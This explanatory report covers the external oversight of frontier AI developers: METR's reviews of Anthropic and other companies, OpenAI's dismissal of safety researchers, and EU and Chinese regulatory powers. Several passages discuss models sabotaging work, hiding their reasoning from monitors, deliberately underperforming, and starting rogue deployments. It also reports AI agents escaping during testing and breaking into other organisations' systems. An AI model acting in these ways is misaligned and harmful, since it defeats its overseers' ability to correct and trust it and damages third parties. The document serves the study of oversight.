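On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

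The three researchers disagreed with OpenAI. Korbak said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had given him no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

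OpenAI did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders could not tell which account was right. A company has the right to dismiss someone who gives away trade secrets, and working with an outside evaluator does not permit an employee to share everything. But "sensitive information" is also what an inspector most needs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators.

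The dismissals may make inspections harder, whichever side is right. In their letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who meets an inspector next year will probably remember that Korbak lost his job and that METR was mentioned. The engineer may answer only the exact question or ask for a company lawyer to be present. Leads such as the name of an abandoned project are easiest to leave out.

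Clear rules would help both the company and its staff. Besides waiving its confidentiality agreements, the company should state in writing before an inspection who may speak to the inspectors and on which subjects. The inspectors can accept a duty of confidentiality, so that an employee who tells them a secret does not make it public. If the company later wants to dismiss someone over those conversations, an independent person should first review what was said.

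An inspector who enters by invitation can ask for these terms but cannot enforce them after leaving. A law could make it illegal to punish an employee for answering an inspector truthfully. It should also protect employees who contact the inspector later to correct or add to an answer, since people often remember important details only after the interview.

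## METR's risk reviews of Anthropic and other developers

METR also checks what AI developers say about the dangers of their models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, its access ranged from a single document to eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Anthropic withheld more from readers of the eleven-week assessment than any developer withheld in the shorter ones.

### The October 2025 review of sabotage risk

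On 28 October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk of sabotage by the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. A model could, for example, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and described the exercise as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose.

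METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access its reviewers had. On 20 August Anthropic sent a small team at METR the full draft, with the planned redactions marked, and opened a shared Slack channel for questions. It also supplied a draft review by its internal critics, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had tested an early version of Opus 4. Because of a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, but it made no changes.

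METR agreed that the risk was low but objected to parts of the argument. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. One remaining objection concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might never need to write down a simple bad intention.

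### The assurance checklist

A safety argument relies on many assumptions, and an outsider may not know which to question. METR therefore uses an assurance checklist, which sets out the assumptions its conclusions depend on. The developer states whether it can confirm each assumption and briefly explains why. METR first used a checklist when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

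The checklist for Anthropic had ten main items. These are some of the most important:

| Assumption to confirm | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| No training aimed to silently reduce a capability covered by the company's safety thresholds | The model could test as weaker than it really is |
| METR knows of any surprising innovation that substantially affects dangerous capabilities | METR might judge the model without its most powerful tools |
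| Training did not directly penalise the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour | The model might learn to stop writing such thoughts down |
| Nobody saw the model deliberately underperform at any point in training | Low test scores might be an act |
| METR's access was good enough to get roughly the model's best performance | Staff might be getting more out of the model than METR could |
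| Researchers know of nothing else essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities | The other questions might have missed something |

The last item is the most useful against omissions. If a company confirms it but has left out something essential, as Volkswagen did with its defeat device, the company has made a false declaration. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that they could object to any they knew were wrong or incomplete.

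METR was not allowed to publish the answers, but its review describes one that turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chains of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure makes the chain of thought a less reliable guide to what a model intends. The original answer looks like an honest mistake, and an auditor who only collected the completed checklist would have accepted it.

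METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for knowledgeable volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the end of its review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from the company's answers. One interview is very little evidence. METR's two safeguards also conflict, because the more employees read the answers, the harder it is to find witnesses who haven't. Inspectors should therefore hold the interviews before the company circulates its answers.

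These methods would fail against a developer that tried to game the review, because the developer writes the answers and chooses most of the documents, and METR cannot punish a lie. Some answers are also hard to check. For example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the "effective compute" behind its models had grown, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing. The checklist works best with a company that is basically honest but may be careless, or one whose employees would object to a false answer.

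Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the report's redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had good reasons for them, and that each was marked where it occurred. The only redacted material that affected METR's assessment was the estimates of effective compute and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public version told readers that METR had received this information.

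### Four companies and the right to leave silently

METR's next project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

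METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

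Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw from the pilot without any public announcement. Readers therefore know that four companies finished, but not whether any others joined and withdrew. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst findings had left, the published report would have made the industry look safer than it was. A company could also use its right to withdraw as leverage, because METR would know that pressing too hard on one point might make the company leave. METR could fix most of these problems by naming the participants at the start.

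Some of METR's other choices also favoured the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. METR says that its need for good relationships affected these decisions. Leaving out weak claims is normally good editing, but readers can't tell whether METR also left out weak claims that flattered a company. The lack of comparisons also makes it harder for a regulator to decide which company to inspect first.

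METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The pilot was useful for learning what four cooperative companies were willing to show, but it was poorly suited to catching a company that wanted to conceal something.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

Two of METR's later reviews of Anthropic reached similar verdicts. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

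Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and imprecise questions. METR also noticed that the company's summary had counted one missing answer as negative. The error was small, but someone reading only the summary could hardly have found it. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers can see how Anthropic's report changed after criticism.

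*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed on 20 October 2026. It examines the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, without the wider access that other METR staff had by then.

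METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. These reservations matter more than the agreement, because the main reason for the agreement will no longer apply if models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

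Anthropic could redact any part of this review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented, none of them to its conclusions. The review's harsh tone supports this account. But readers see only the reviews that a company did not veto, and a veto can leave no sign that a review existed. An evaluator can at least describe the gap left by a redaction. If a company insists on a veto, the evaluator should at least announce the review before starting it, so that people will ask what happened if it never appears.

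### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

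METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models can do much of the work of building better models, AI may advance too fast for safety work or regulation to keep up. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 weeks of work for one person. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

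METR's "employee-like" access still had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR received more than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this split. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for the change, but outsiders still have no independent figure for how much computing it uses for safety.

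### What METR concluded

Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR was very uncertain about the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Under other assumptions, for instance about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

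METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

The interviews helped METR work out what had caused the acceleration. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried many more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since someone who programs an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the chips to run it.

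METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much AI had contributed. The answer depends heavily on evidence that readers cannot see.

### Anthropic's public and private statements

Anthropic had given its own estimate in a public risk report in August. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It also said it was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

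METR read the private version of the report, which gave more detail. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the same document, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

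| Source | What it says about the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August 2026 | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report, August 2026 | Just below 2, probably less, but plausibly more |
| METR's calculation from one private indicator | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgement, October 2026 | About 2, but possibly 1.3 or 3 |

Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI. For its overall judgement, METR compared recent progress with an earlier period and included other causes, such as hiring. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic's public statement could therefore have been correct even if METR's estimate is right.

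The public statement was still less informative than it should have been. A reader told that the figure was below 2 could reasonably have imagined it was 1.3, and would not have known that Anthropic thought it might already be above 2. The difference affected a safety judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed their early-warning threshold.

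The comparison is a good argument for letting evaluators read the private version of a company's report, because someone who saw only the public version could not have made the comparison. Anthropic also deserves credit for METR's criticism becoming public, since the company could redact any non-public information from the review.

### Were the redactions justified?

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's assessment includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

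Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he defended them, saying the missing details were valuable trade secrets and might help rivals speed up their research.

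This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. The assessment is about the danger of AI research accelerating, and publishing a method for faster research could increase that danger. Even a number alone may help a competitor by showing that a large improvement is possible and worth looking for.

Almost any good evidence about the speed of research could help a competitor, so if that risk is enough to justify a redaction, a company can always withhold the most important evidence on this subject. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and it alone decided what to redact. In 2025 METR publicly called the company's redactions justified. This time METR only reported Anthropic's reason, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

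Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not also have to trust them on difficult scientific questions. She works for METR, though the essay gives her own views. She argues that if evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can copy safety methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster AI can take part in setting standards. Publication also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

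Her distinction applies to the November assessment. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. Readers might well have interpreted the figures differently from METR, though they have little reason to suspect METR of inventing them.

Anthropic could protect its trade secrets without making readers rely entirely on one evaluator. It could let METR publish broad ranges instead of exact values, or let a second evaluator study the same evidence and report separately whether it agrees. It could also agree to publish the redacted passages after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors. METR could publish a hash of the full assessment now, so that readers could later verify that the text had not been changed.

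### What a statement about redactions can vouch for

METR attaches a short statement about redactions to its recent reports. The statements sound alike, but they were made under very different terms.

| Engagement | The company's power over publication | METR's statement about missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Check for confidential information | Redactions justified; a few affected the assessment |
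| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Silent exit; redaction of its own information | Nothing else important missing, except where noted |
| Light review, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| Research speed-up, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence redacted |

As in the Hugging Face investigation, readers rely on an outsider to tell them about the missing passages, but the outsider also decides which ones are important. In the pilot, companies removed some details that supported METR's main points, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A reader interested in a different question, such as which company was most careless, might have considered the missing details very important.

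Even when nothing is redacted, the public may also not have seen all the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues' review had no redactions, but it discussed a risk report whose public version left out some examples. Those examples had led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a similar gap. Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public tests and a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate.

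An evaluator also cannot vouch for evidence that the company never showed it. METR can say that Anthropic cancelled the check on computing, but not what the check would have found. When evaluators list a company's redactions, they should therefore also list the requests it refused and the checks it cancelled.

### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

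One member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Disclosure helps readers, but an evaluator whose staff may want to work for a company has less incentive to criticise it. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

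Even so, METR has criticized Anthropic more harshly than an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would have. It called one report's evidence inadequate and another's far from adequate, and it told the public that most of its best evidence was missing.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors or cancel an examination it dislikes. Anthropic ended the check on computing either shortly before Amodei promised ongoing access or within seven weeks afterward, and METR could only report this.

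## What regulators have demanded: the EU's AI Act and China's filing rules

Anthropic was free to cancel part of METR's study, but a regulator with statutory powers can fine a company that refuses to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had this power over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its AI Office does most of the supervision. The Act's duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

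The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would qualify.

### What a developer must write down

Article 53 of the Act requires a developer to write technical documentation for each model, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of this documentation. The developer must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that releases a model openly need not write the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

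| Subject | What the developer must document | What Annex XI does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Architecture, number of parameters, training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | The code and settings that ran |
| Data | Types and sources, how the developer obtained and filtered them, number of data points | A list of files, or the order in which the model trained on them |
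| Computing | Amount used (for example in FLOP), training time, known or estimated energy use | Chip accounts and job logs |
| Testing, for models with systemic risk | Methods and results, attempts to make the model misbehave, later adjustments to the model | The model's full answers |
| History of the run | No specific item | Checkpoints, abandoned runs, who approved what |

This documentation is the developer's own declaration. If the developer counts its data in tokens, the documentation includes the figures an official needs to check the declared FLOP by simple arithmetic. But a dishonest company could calculate one figure from the others to make them agree, and the required documentation does not include the chip log that might expose this.

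The documentation can also be incomplete. Article 53 requires a developer to describe each model it puts on the market, but not to list every model it has trained. Annex XI leaves open whether the computing total should include discarded work, such as the final phase that Marin threw away.

### Records promised in the Code of Practice

Developers can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it that month, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

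Signatories promise to keep their model documentation, including older versions, for ten years after a model's release. They also send the AI Office a safety report for each model with systemic risk. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can look at some of the evidence behind a score, although the company draws the samples.

Signatories also promise to keep track of their main decisions about risk. They do not have to compile this material until the AI Office asks for it. This saves paperwork, but a file compiled after a request is easier to tidy up than one that staff wrote at the time.

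The Code could help officials work out whom to ask. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring how they are managed, and providing assurance. The signatory must describe this arrangement in its safety framework and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a company releases a model despite a bad test result, officials should be able to find out whose job it was to object.

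Other promises are vaguer. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the Code does not define in practical terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- For a minor update or a low-risk model, evaluators could question the model and receive minimal information about it.
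- For a large jump in ability, they could see some of its internal activity and receive substantial information.
- For a still larger change, they could have full access, including permission to train the model further.

Practice has often fallen short of this. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. An official who thinks that was too short would have trouble identifying a rule it broke.

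### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for its documentation or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The additional information probably includes the job logs, chip accounts and staff messages that Annex XI leaves out. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and state the fines for false answers.

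The company's authorised representatives or its lawyers may supply the answers, but the company remains responsible if an answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Officials are therefore likely to receive carefully drafted letters, and may never deal directly with the engineers who know most about a training run.

EU law often distinguishes a simple request for information from a binding decision that requires it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, has both. A platform can be fined for answering a simple request falsely, but not for ignoring it. If the platform ignores a binding decision, it can be penalized for that too, but it can challenge the decision in court.

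Article 91 of the AI Act mentions only one kind of request, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with it. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request. The Commission seems to be taking a gentler route. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes how the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one. The company risks a fine if it ignores that too, while a false answer is punishable from the start.

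The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. If Anthropic had given the Commission its mistaken first answer about training pressure on its models' chains of thought, whether the Commission could fine it would have depended on how carefully Anthropic had checked the answer.

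The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for a false answer as for a breach of the developer's main duties. This is a better design than the DSA's, which sets a maximum of 1 percent of turnover for a false answer and 6 percent for a serious breach, so a platform may be tempted to lie about a breach and risk the smaller fine.

Under its procedural rules of July 2026, the European Commission can also reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It normally has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a new request, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. A lie discovered after six years could therefore go unpunished if the Commission took no such step in the meantime.

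### Evaluations of a model

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers that the Commission has over model developers. The Commission can request information, then conduct evaluations, and finally require a developer to change, restrict or withdraw a model.

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states are represented. Under the European Commission's text of Article 92, it can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

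The procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand source code, parameters, employee-level access, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while using it. It can also set minimum speeds, so a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. METR's investigators could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Commission could demand access to such a model if the Act covers it.

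The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. When judging their independence, it must consider shared staff or resources and any contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could create difficulties for METR, which has worked under agreements with several developers. Applying the rule strictly would avoid conflicts of interest but could exclude many of the people with the most experience inside these companies.

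The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks. The unit could run about 14 studies of that size at once if it did nothing else.

The Commission has stronger leverage in an emergency. If there is a risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a breach, the procedural rules let it take interim measures before opening formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market, and a similar threat helped end Volkswagen's deception.

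### Can the Commission question staff or enter offices?

The Commission cannot compel interviews or enter premises when it investigates a general-purpose model as such, because neither Articles 91 and 92 nor the procedural rules give it those powers. It can invite an engineer to an interview, but the engineer can decline.

The AI Office has wider powers over some AI systems (products built around a model, such as chatbots). In July 2026 an EU law called the Digital Omnibus on AI added Article 75a to the Act. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, officials can now enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy its records and seal rooms. They can also ask staff for explanations and record the answers.

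These powers apply only to the AI Office's supervision under Article 75(1) (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75a*). This supervision covers systems that run on a general-purpose model made by the same company, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Exceptions include systems for law enforcement and border management (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

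The DSA gives the Commission similar powers over very large platforms.

| Power | General-purpose models (Articles 91 and 92) | AI systems (Article 75a) | Very large platforms (DSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain documents | By request | By examining and copying records on site | By request or on site |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Question staff | No power to compel answers | During an inspection | During an inspection, or in an interview if the person consents |
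| Examine the technology | Access to the model, its code and parameters | Examination of data and other material on site | Access to databases and algorithms, with explanations |

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so officials could visit OpenAI's Dublin office and ask employees about the chatbot. Learning how OpenAI trained the underlying model would be harder. The company could object that the question concerns the model and falls outside the inspection. And most of the people who could answer work in the United States, where the AI Office has no right of entry.

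The European Commission's *Article 75* requires national authorities to help the AI Office with inspections in their territory. In the autumn, the Commission was still working on procedures for the new investigations and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Rijo describes an October draft under which only a company's outside advisers would have access to the file.

Without interviews, an investigation of a model depends heavily on what the company puts in writing. The AI Office has partly made up for this with a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models, but it still relies on employees to come forward on their own. Lawmakers should extend the Article 75a powers to investigations of models, since engineers are often the only people who know which records to ask for.

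### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which requires them to test their models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

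Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests that week without naming the companies. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored models after release. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

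The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A missing summary is easy to notice because the summary is supposed to be public. Checking whether a published summary leaves something out is much harder, and may require a search like the one the newspapers' experts carried out at OpenAI.

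Models that were on the market before August 2025 have more time to comply. Full enforcement for them starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. California's attorney general made a similar complaint about OpenAI's replies to its subpoenas a month later.

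The Commission asked for more detail about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

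As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company. The companies' replies to its formal requests were not public, so outsiders could not tell whether the requests had produced much more information than the companies had volunteered.

### Does the Act cover models still in research?

Both companies' agents escaped during testing, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

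The Act strongly supports this reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity before release. It also excludes models made and used solely for scientific research, as *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) points out. On this reading, an accident in a laboratory may break other laws, such as those against hacking, but the developer's duties under the AI Act begin when it releases the model.

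Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, makes the opposing argument that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, describes the excluded models as those used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Under the same recital, a model used purely internally stays outside the Act only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that relies on an unreleased model to write the software behind its chatbot might fail that test.

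Article 55 also supports a wider reading, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. That requirement would make little sense if the Act never applied before release. Developers can also have to notify the Commission before training ends, if they learn that a model will reach the compute threshold. Stanciuc relays Bloomberg's report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

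A weaker argument is that the agents were being tested in "real-world conditions" once they were inside another company's computers, and an exception in Article 2 keeps such testing within the Act. But the Act defines this testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The companies have the better argument when a model was used only for research. The Commission's case is stronger if the company also used the model in its business, or if the failure involved a model the company had already released. About 5 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put that model on the European market, it would be hard to argue that the model was still in research.

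Whether an unreleased model is exempt from the Act depends partly on records that only the company has, such as access lists and usage logs. METR's investigators had agreed to ask whether OpenAI used its unreleased models for anything besides testing, and the Commission needs to ask the same question. A company could refuse to answer by arguing that the Act does not apply, leaving a court to decide. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to hand over the records needed to decide whether a model is exempt.

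### China's filing procedure

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Providers must complete a safety assessment and a filing for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice covers most chatbots.

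The developer applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national office also reviews the application. The developer submits:

- an application form;
- a safety assessment of the model;
- the service agreement for users;
- the rules it gave to the people who labelled its training data;
- a list of keywords that the service blocks;
- the questions it used to test the model.

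By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the procedure.

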